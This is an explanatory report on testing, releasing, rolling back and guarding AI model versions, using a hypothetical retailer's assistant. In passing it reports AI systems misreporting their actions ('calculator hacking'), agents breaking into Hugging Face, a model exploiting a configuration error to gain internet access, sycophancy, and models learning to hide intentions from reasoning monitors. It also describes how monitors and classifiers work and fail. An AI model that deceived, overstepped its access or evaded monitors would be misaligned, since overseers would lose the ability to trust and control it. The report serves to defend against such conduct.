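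OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses simulated conversations to forecast how often a model will misbehave once released. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a software correction made after the model's release. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

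The method was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The simulation had less of an advantage over a much simpler forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. The retailer's weekly versions will usually differ less than successive GPT-5 models do, so in most weeks a replay may add little to last week's rates. The retailer would run it to catch the occasional sharp change.

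The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

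Tools make a realistic environment hard to build. If the retailer replayed refund conversations against its live payment software, the candidate could send people money. In a test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code files, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The retailer's equivalent would be a test copy of its order database, restored to its state when the customer wrote.

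The retailer should run the current version and the candidate on the same recent conversations, rather than compare the candidate with the current version's score from a month ago. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

Replay cannot replace a test set built from forbidden requests. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a random sample of 100,000 of the retailer's requests, only about 100 seek something forbidden. A version that fails on 1% of forbidden requests would fail about once in that sample, but 49 times in the purpose-built set of 4,900. Replay is better suited to finding over-refusal, flattery and faults that nobody thought to write a test for. OpenAI's retrospective analysis found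 that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it to users, but that is one fairly common fault and is weak evidence that replay would catch rarer ones.

### Retesting the guardrails

The retailer tuned its filters on the current version's replies, so they may miss the candidate's failures if those are worded differently. Suppose both versions draft a forbidden reply to 1% of forbidden requests. If the output filter catches 90% of the current version's drafts, 0.1% of the requests succeed. If it catches only half of the candidate's, 0.5% succeed, five times as many, even though both models fail equally often without the filter. Testing with the filters on would reveal this problem, while testing with them off would reveal a weakened model whose failures the filters currently catch.

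Probes need retesting even when the wording of the replies stays the same. A simple probe multiplies the model's internal activations, h, by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

The system flags the request when the score s exceeds a threshold. Retraining changes the activations by Δh, so the score changes by w · Δh even though the probe stays the same.

Even a small shift in the probe's scores can greatly change how many requests it wrongly flags or misses. Suppose scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve and the threshold is set to flag one in a thousand, which wrongly flags about 1,000 customers a day. If retraining raises every score by half a standard deviation, that number rises to about 4,800. If it lowers every score by the same amount, there are fewer false alarms, but with an original recall of 97%, missed forbidden requests would rise from 30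 a day to about 84.

A new threshold restores the old performance if all scores shift by the same amount. But if the scores of harmful and harmless requests shift by different amounts, they may overlap more, and the retailer then has to train a new probe on the candidate's activations. Light fine-tuning might leave the old probe working well, but the size of the shift depends on the data and the learning rate, so a probe that worked on last week's model may not work on this week's. The adaptive training method of Goel and colleagues avoids this problem because its probe uses activations from the frozen reference model. The retailer could do the same in production, but it would have to run a second model on every request, and the probe would not measure how the new version processes the request.

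Some guardrails are monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They can catch a plan to cheat more easily if the model writes it down, and training can change how much the model writes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore treats "monitorability", how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour, as a property to measure during training and again before deployment.

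### Safety cases and reviews by stage

Test scores need an accompanying argument for why passing the tests makes a release acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

For the retailer, one claim in such a case might be that fewer than one in a thousand attempts to obtain a stranger's address succeed. The evidence would be zero failures in 3,000 prompts. Staff would also have to list the assumptions behind the argument, including that the prompts resemble real attempts, that the grader recognises a disclosed address and that the permission check on order records works. A weekly retraining run doesn't change the permission check but may make the grader less reliable,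 so staff can use the list to see what to retest.

OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

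The guidelines cover training, but The Indian Express notes that they exclude internal and public deployment. Besides the thresholds for test recognition, they advise developers to penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks and to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They also advise against showing a model's reasoning to automated graders. If the graders rewarded or punished the reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

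The November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers deployment as well. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves from employees to the public. Each review examines the safeguards together with the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises what happens at each stage:

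| Stage | Conditions and checks |
|---|---|
| Research | No live internet access; monitors track all activity by frontier models |
| Before use by employees | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors detect unsafe actions |
| Before public release | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

OpenAI says these controls have disrupted its work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

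OpenAI still makes the final decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. The November post says only that the advisory group "may" review decisions about moving between stages, so it is unclear how often it does.

A full review every week would be too slow for the retailer, and large developers face the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI planned automated tests to keep up with frequent model updates, supplemented by deeper reviews. The retailer could similarly use the weekly gate to check that the assumptions in its safety case still hold, and have people reconsider the whole argument when the base model changes or the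 assistant gains a new tool.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI offers them as needed, including unfinished model versions, source code, training and test data, and discussions with researchers. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR, which measures AI capabilities and risks, is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

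Transluce has the task closest to checking a release gate because it will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this first engagement lasts six weeks and that Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up study in early 2027 that will examine, among other things, how test results inform release decisions.

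OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

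OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms allow real criticism of the tests. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so an outsider may know that a test is sound without knowing whether failing it stopped a release.

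Outsiders can run some tests without the company's permission. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With the public data, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The team also suggests that developers publish their forecasts before release and the measured rates afterwards. Everyone could then see a large miss, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's measured rates, because they come from private logs.

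## How is a new version released in stages and withdrawn?

The retailer's candidate has passed the gate, but it has been tested only on past conversations and prompts that staff wrote. Customers may use it differently, and it may run differently on the production servers. The retailer therefore releases it in stages, each reaching more people.

### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | Who gets the candidate's replies | What the stage can reveal |
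|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Slow replies, crashes and bad answers to today's requests |
| Canary release | A small share of customers | Common faults in whole conversations, including failed tool calls |
| A/B test | A larger random group | Effects on complaints, repeat contacts and sales |
| Full release | Everyone | Rare harms, and faults that need full load |

In a shadow run, the software sends copies of live requests to the candidate version and logs its replies, while customers see only the current version's replies. This resembles OpenAI's replay of old conversations, but it uses requests as they arrive and the real servers. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested shadow runs on simulated upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot's. Of the faults detected before activation, isolated tests found 60% and shadow runs found the other 40%.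 Isolated tests never revealed unstable retries, which depend on live timing. The proportions could be quite different for a customer-service assistant.

A shadow run can follow a conversation for only one reply, because the customer sees and responds to the current version's reply. This may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. As with replayed conversations, the retailer must keep the candidate's tool calls away from its live payment software.

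In a canary release, some customers receive the new version's replies while staff look for signs that something is broken. An A/B test usually needs larger groups and more time because it measures whether the new version is better. The result depends on the measure used. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Both comparisons need a control group that uses the current version at the same time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic may be changing while an operator compares a retrained model with its predecessor. If couriers go on strike during the retailer's canary release, complaints will rise whichever version is answering customers. If the retailer compared these complaints with last week's, it would wrongly blame the candidate. The retailer should also assign whole customers to a version at random, so that nobody changes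 version halfway through a conversation.

### Why a canary release can miss a severe harm

With 1% of traffic, the canary group sends 10,000 requests a day, which is enough to reveal common faults. If the candidate refused 1% of legitimate requests instead of 0.5%, staff would see about 100 refusals a day, compared with 50 in a control group of the same size.

Now suppose the candidate discloses a stranger's address once in 100,000 requests. The chance of seeing no disclosure in N requests is about e^(−N/100,000):

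| Exposure | Requests | Expected disclosures | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for a day | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% for a week | 70,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10% for a week | 700,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| All traffic for a day | 1,000,000 | 10 | Below 0.01% |

This rate is realistic for the retailer. One request in a thousand is forbidden, so a version that fulfils 1% of forbidden requests causes harm once in 100,000 requests. Even if a retrained version fulfilled 2%, there would be a 25% chance of a week without a case. These figures assume that monitoring finds every disclosure. If it finds only half, the original 50% chance of a week with no detected disclosures rises to 70%.

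*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing prompt changes to 5% to 10% of traffic and monitoring them for 24 to 48 hours. The retailer would collect between 50,000 and 200,000 requests in that time. The chance of seeing no disclosure would be 61% with 50,000 requests and 14% with 200,000. The paper recommends a canary release of this size for finding delays, errors and drops in quality, and it suits that purpose.

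A larger canary group reveals the first disclosure sooner but does not reduce the harm done before it. On average, the first disclosure comes after 100,000 requests, which takes ten days with 1% of traffic and one day with 10%. A small group limits further disclosures while staff investigate. If they take a day to respond, customers in the 1% group suffer 0.1 further disclosures on average, compared with ten after a full release.

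A week without incidents is therefore weak evidence about rare, severe harms. The retailer still has to rely on its purpose-written tests, since the canary group sends only about 70 forbidden requests a week. It also needs controls that work whatever the model writes, such as the permission check on order records. A shadow run on all traffic would produce about ten disclosures a day without any reaching a customer, but the retailer would have to run a second model on a million requests, and graders would still have to find the ten disclosures. No stage can test for attacks that people devise after studying the new version, so the retailer should keep the old version ready to restore after full release.

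### When to stop a release

Staff should stop the release after one confirmed disclosure of an address, without waiting for a statistical test. They need a different rule for complaints or refusals, because two groups of customers will rarely produce exactly the same number of either, even if the versions are equally good.

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff use it once. If they test the accumulated results every day for a week and stop at the first significant difference, the chance rises to about 17%, because the measured difference varies by chance and each check is another opportunity to find it at an extreme. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm.

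Developers at Netflix often repeated such tests to find faults early, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022). Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical groups, testing after every new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while their sequential test, designed for repeated checking, raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated surveys, where an ordinary test had raised a false alarm in about 35% of runs by the 2,500th respondent.

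One correction is the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Johari and colleagues adapted for a commercial A/B testing platform. Suppose the retailer's canary and control groups are the same size, and each complaint comes from a different customer. If the versions are equally good, a complaint is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. After n complaints, k of them from the canary group, staff calculate:

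Λ = 2ⁿ · k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Λ measures how much better the complaints fit an uneven split than an even one, averaged over every possible split. Staff stop the release if the canary group has more complaints and Λ reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, each new complaint leaves Λ unchanged on average. Because Λ starts at 1, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false-alarm rate stays below 5% however often staff check.

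If 17 of the first 20 complaints come from the canary group, Λ is about 44 and the release stops. If 16 do, Λ is about 10 and the release continues. An ordinary test run once would have raised an alarm at 15, so frequent checking requires somewhat stronger evidence.

The courier strike would increase complaints in both groups and leave the expected split even, so it would not invalidate this test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests of this kind for counts of software errors and failures.

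Staff also need a rule for ending a test when nothing seems wrong, since a comparison of identical versions could otherwise continue forever. Lindon and colleagues end a test once they can rule out, with high confidence, any difference larger than a tolerance chosen by the developer. They also compare the whole range of results, not just the average, because a new version could have the same average delay as the old one but leave a few customers waiting for a minute.

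At Netflix, the sequential test took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices and, in another case, 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The company's previous approach would have taken 30 minutes or longer. Detection would be slower at the retailer, because its canary group sends only about seven requests a minute.

### Rolling back the whole configuration

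A rollback should restore the complete configuration, including any search index or data processing on which the model depends, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues. For the retailer, one numbered release should record:

- the base weights and the adapter;
- the system prompt and the software that assembles it;
- the search index and the model that produced its embeddings;
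- the filters, the probes and their thresholds;
- the serving code, which runs the model on the hardware, and its settings.

Suppose the new adapter raises the probe's scores, and staff raise the threshold to match. If they later restore the old adapter but keep the new threshold, the probe will miss more forbidden requests than it did before the update. Each part worked in its original release, but nobody has tested the two together.

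Operators can avoid such mixtures by leaving old releases unchanged. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a guardrail service that runs each new version alongside the previous one and moves customers over gradually. Operators can then return to the old version mostly by redirecting traffic, although running both versions takes more hardware.

Staff can sometimes limit the damage before a full rollback by editing the prompt, tightening a threshold, turning off the refund tool or pausing the assistant. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt before it restored the old weights. But a hurried edit is an untested change, so it needs its own entry in the release record.

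### Faults that arrived without retraining

Four incidents at two companies show why the release record has to cover more than weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in how the company served its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes to its coding tool. The other two incidents involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Parts of the last column are inferences from the companies' reports.

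| Change | Time until the fix or reversal | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers, August 2025 | 30 days | Continuous quality tests on production servers |
| A server setting corrupted Claude's text, August 2025 | 8 days | A test for unexpected characters |
| A code change exposed a compiler bug, August 2025 | 10 days, or 18 for one model | Tests sensitive enough to distinguish working from broken code |
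| Claude Code reasoned less by default, March 2026 | 34 days | A gradual release with user feedback |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Staff use of the exact public version |
| A new prompt shortened Claude Code's replies, April 2026 | 4 days | Broader tests for each model |
| Someone edited Grok's prompt without permission, May 2025 | A few hours | A review that nobody could bypass |
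| New code gave Grok outdated instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | A test of the complete text sent to the model |

Anthropic gave detailed percentages only for the first fault, which initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

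Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its benchmarks and early releases to small canary groups missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A week-long canary release starting on 5 August would have ended long before the traffic change. The three faults overlapped, so the complaints showed no clear pattern, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

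The compiler bug appeared because Anthropic removed an old workaround after fixing what it believed was the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in the code that quickly finds the most probable next tokens. That code sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A test that sent prompts one at a time could easily have missed the bug.

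In the first Claude Code change, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, even though its tests showed slightly lower performance on most tasks. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, so Anthropic reversed the change. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. The bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

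The third change was an instruction for Claude Code to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing found no loss, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. For changes that might reduce performance, Anthropic has promised broader tests, gradual releases and soak periods, which give problems time to appear before wider release. It did not publish the share of users that any of these three changes affected.

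Users noticed Grok's faults more easily. In May 2025, the chatbot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that xAI resolved the problem after a few hours. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and it promised stricter reviews, public prompts and a 24-hour monitoring team. The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an employee's prompt change for an incident that February.

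These promises did not prevent the July incident, in which Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update had added outdated instructions, including one not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Staff saw bad replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the chatbot. Reviewing edits to the main prompt might not have caught a change made elsewhere in the code, so an operator needs to test and record the final text that reaches the model. xAI did not publish what share of users was affected in either incident.

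### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old version does not reverse refunds already paid or recall emails already sent. The faulty version may also have stored a false memory, such as "this customer has free returns for 90 days", which the software will keep adding to the restored version's input. In open conversations, that input also includes any promises the faulty version made.

A withdrawn version's fault can also return through training data. A week of canary traffic adds 70,000 requests to the retailer's log, along with the candidate's replies and customers' reactions. If staff include these records in the next training run, the next candidate may learn the behaviour they have just withdrawn. The retailer should therefore attach the release number to every reply, tool call and stored memory, so that staff can find the affected records, correct what they can and exclude the rest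 from training.

Rolling back a model can't withdraw output that has already spread elsewhere. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes xAI's explanation of a later problem with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI adjusted the prompt, because restoring an earlier Grok would not have removed the meme from the web.

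### When a supplier controls the version

The retailer buys access to its base model from another company and can usually pin a version, which means requesting one specific release instead of the newest. This prevents the supplier from replacing the weights without warning, but the serving code may still change. Willison cites Anthropic's notice that a change to its serving software had degraded some replies from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, although the version number stayed the same.

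Someone using a finished product has even less control, because the supplier also chooses the prompt and default settings. Anthropic says that the 2026 Claude Code faults did not affect its API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model. Fortune (2026) reports that some subscribers to the coding tool cancelled, and others felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

Customers can collect their own evidence with regression tests, a fixed set of tasks they repeat to see whether anything has become worse. If the retailer runs 1,000 prompts a day and the assistant normally passes 90%, chance typically moves the score by about one percentage point. A three-point drop would stand out, but with only 100 prompts the same drop would look like ordinary variation. Even 1,000 prompts would probably miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error in its early weeks, when it would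 have affected only about eight of them.

The tests should use the retailer's own tasks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* found that additions to a prompt affected formatting, use of sources and instruction-following differently. A supplier's average score could therefore improve while the retailer's assistant became worse.

Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the old model. The retailer's adapter was trained for those particular weights, so the retailer has to train a new one, set new filter thresholds and choose a new reference version. Once the supplier turns off the old model, the retailer can no longer roll back to it, so it should finish the staged release several weeks before the retirement date. It should also save the old reference version's replies to its test prompts while it can still generate them.

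## How do guardrails at inference time decide what to stop?

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer's assistant: "Order 4471 hasn't come. My neighbour's came yesterday, so what address did you send hers to?" The first sentence is routine, but the retailer forbids the assistant from giving out another customer's address. Before the customer gets a reply, several controls are applied, and each examines something different.

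### One message through the layers

| Layer | What it examines | What it might find here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Patterns in the message, such as card numbers or extreme length | Nothing |
| Input classifier | The message, perhaps with the earlier conversation | A likely request for someone else's address |
| System prompt and trained refusals | Everything the model reads | An instruction to protect other customers' details |
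| Streaming check | The reply so far, as the model writes it | The start of an address |
| Output classifier | The finished reply | A disclosed address |
| Format check | The structure of the reply | An order number with a missing digit |
| Grounding check | The reply's claims beside the retrieved records | A delivery date that is not in the order record |

Fixed rules are ordinary code. They are fast and give the same result every time, but a list of patterns can't cover all the ways customers can ask for an address. The input classifier handles varied wording better. If its score is below the threshold, the message goes to the model.

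The system prompt and trained refusals work through the model itself, so they are not guardrails in the sense used here, but they account for much of the refusing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later searches for misuse as successive layers. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

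A streaming check scores the reply while the model is still writing it. In the streaming guardrails that *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares, a reply counts as unsafe if the check triggers at any point, so frequent checking creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token of a 300-token reply had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the check wrongly, the check would cut off about 0.3% of harmless replies, or 3,000 a day for the retailer. The real figure would probably be lower, because scores for neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together.

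An output classifier can check the complete reply, but the system must hold the text back until the model finishes, or the customer may read the address before the classifier can block it. The last two checks look for errors instead of forbidden content. A format check confirms, for example, that a refund amount is a number. A grounding check compares the reply's claims with the retrieved order record or returns policy.

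Adding filters raises recall most when they miss different requests. If two filters each miss 10% of forbidden requests and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. Filters trained on similar examples, however, will probably share many mistakes. False alarms also accumulate. Three filters that each wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate requests could together block up to 1.5%, or about 15,000 customers a day. Chained checks also slow a service down, according to *Protect* (2025) by Avinash, Pareek and Hada, who work for FutureAGI, a company that sells guardrails.

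### What the system does after a flag

Refusing is the simplest response, but it would leave the customer without help on order 4471. The model could instead give a partial answer, tracing that order and declining to discuss the neighbour's. The model has to write this answer because a classifier only outputs a label or a score.

Redaction replaces the forbidden part of a reply with a placeholder. It works well for an address or card number, which software can locate, but poorly when the meaning of a whole paragraph is harmful. Falling back to a less capable model makes sense when the danger comes from the main model's ability, as with advanced hacking. A weaker model could still reveal the neighbour's address, so the retailer's fallback should have no access to order records.

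A guardrail can also pause a task. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. When its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before the task continues. In software that calls the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. Asking the user is reasonable when the model may have exceeded its instructions, but it does not protect against a user who wants the forbidden result.

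Review by the retailer's own staff avoids that problem but is expensive. Suppose a filter catches 970 of the 1,000 forbidden requests each day and wrongly flags 1,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing all 1,970 flagged requests at two minutes each would take about 66 hours of work a day. The retailer might therefore reserve human review for decisions such as large refunds.

Some checks run after the user has received the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company sometimes runs its slower classifier this way to avoid delay while still being able to intervene. The retailer could correct a mistaken refund promise an hour later, but it could not undo the disclosure of an address.

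The right response may also depend on the account. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### How developers build a safety classifier

A classifier starts with a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic calls a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. For instance, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but restricts content about purifying certain controlled chemicals. The permitted list matters because it supplies harmless examples close to the boundary. The retailer's version could permit questions about a customer's own deliveries and restrict questions about anyone else's.

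Developers then need examples of both kinds. They often generate these with language models, because real harmful requests are rare and hard to collect. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a family of guardrail models on 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic examples, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some were similarly worded pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as dangerous. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful replies, so the team used base models to produce those.

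To label each example, the Qwen Team had several of its models vote. The resulting labels had an F1 score above 0.9 when compared with human judgements. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful cases that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1.

Existing public labels can be poor. Avinash and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassess examples from public and private collections, and its labels differed from the originals in about 21% of cases. Of the 10,079 changes to text labels, 9,738 were from violation to acceptable. The team attributes this to keyword-based labeling, which would teach a classifier to flag words regardless of context. They audited only samples of the changes, though, so some of the new labels may also be wrong.

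During training, the classifier produces a probability p that an example is harmful, and the training software calculates a loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. If the classifier gives a harmful example a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much larger correction.

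The mix of training examples also affects the result. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive in borderline cases. For the same reason, staff cannot treat the score as the probability of harm in live traffic. Suppose half of the retailer's training examples are forbidden requests, but one in a thousand live requests is. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated to its training data, a score of 0.5 then means a live request has about a 0.1% chance of being forbidden.

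The last step is to choose thresholds using realistic traffic. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false alarms. For example, the system could raise the share of wrongly flagged multi-turn conversations in the public WildChat collection by no more than half a percentage point.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead combined the error rates into a single weighted score. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A classifier tuned this way will wrongly flag security professionals more often than other users, and the team considered this acceptable. The retailer might weight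 its errors differently, since most of its hard cases come from ordinary customers.

### Fixed categories or a policy read at run time

Many guardrail models have built-in categories. Meta's Llama Guard is the oldest well-known line. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety models, lists Llama Guard versions from 2023 to 2025 and reports that none of them outputs explanations for its decisions or accepts categories defined by the operator.

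Qwen3Guard has nine categories, including violence, personal information and, for inputs only, jailbreaks. It labels content safe, controversial or unsafe, and operators can choose to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team trained stricter and looser classifiers on different mixtures of examples and labeled content controversial where their predictions conflicted. A separate streaming version is trained to score each token, so it can stop a reply while the model is writing it.

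Test sets differ in what they count as unsafe. On the Aegis prompts, the version with eight billion weights had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode did better, with 82.8% against 68.9% for strict mode. The report's average of 90.0% across seven English prompt tests uses the better mode's score on each test. With either mode fixed, the average falls to about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an older competitor. The lower figure is more relevant to the retailer, which would have to choose one mode before seeing each message.

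None of the nine categories covers a reply that promises a 90-day return window instead of a 14-day one. OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier infers the policy's boundary from labelled examples rather than from the policy's text, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative. An operator supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. The model is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. With this model, the retailer could change its returns rule by editing a paragraph. Staff would then have to test and record that paragraph as another part of the release.

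This flexibility takes a lot of computation. OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computing to safety reasoning in some recent launches. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then examines only that content. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

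Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of several policies at once, versus 43.2% for GPT-5. The scores look low partly because an answer counts only if the model gets every policy right. If there were five independent policies, 86% accuracy on each would give a score of about 47%.

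More recent models can apply custom policies with less compute. *TRACE* lists YuFeng-XGuard (2026), which accepts custom categories and explains its decisions. Its developers trained it on 2.8 million examples, and its smallest version has only 0.6 billion weights. A guardrail that accepts a custom policy may still apply it incorrectly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests for this by requiring a guardrail to identify every rule that an exchange breaks, including rules from policy frameworks the guardrail did not see in training.

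Smaller classifiers are still useful. *Opir* (2026) describes GLiGuard, a safety classifier with 300 million weights, as one of several attempts to reduce cost with some loss of coverage and accuracy. The retailer could use a small fixed-category model on every message and apply its written returns policy only when a conversation mentions refunds.

### Short decisions and written reasoning

A guardrail can output only a label or write out its reasoning first. If the retailer's guardrail wrote 200 tokens of reasoning for every request, it would generate 200 million tokens a day. The gain in accuracy has to justify this extra computation, and Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) note in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that earlier reasoning guardrails did not consistently outperform those that only output a label.

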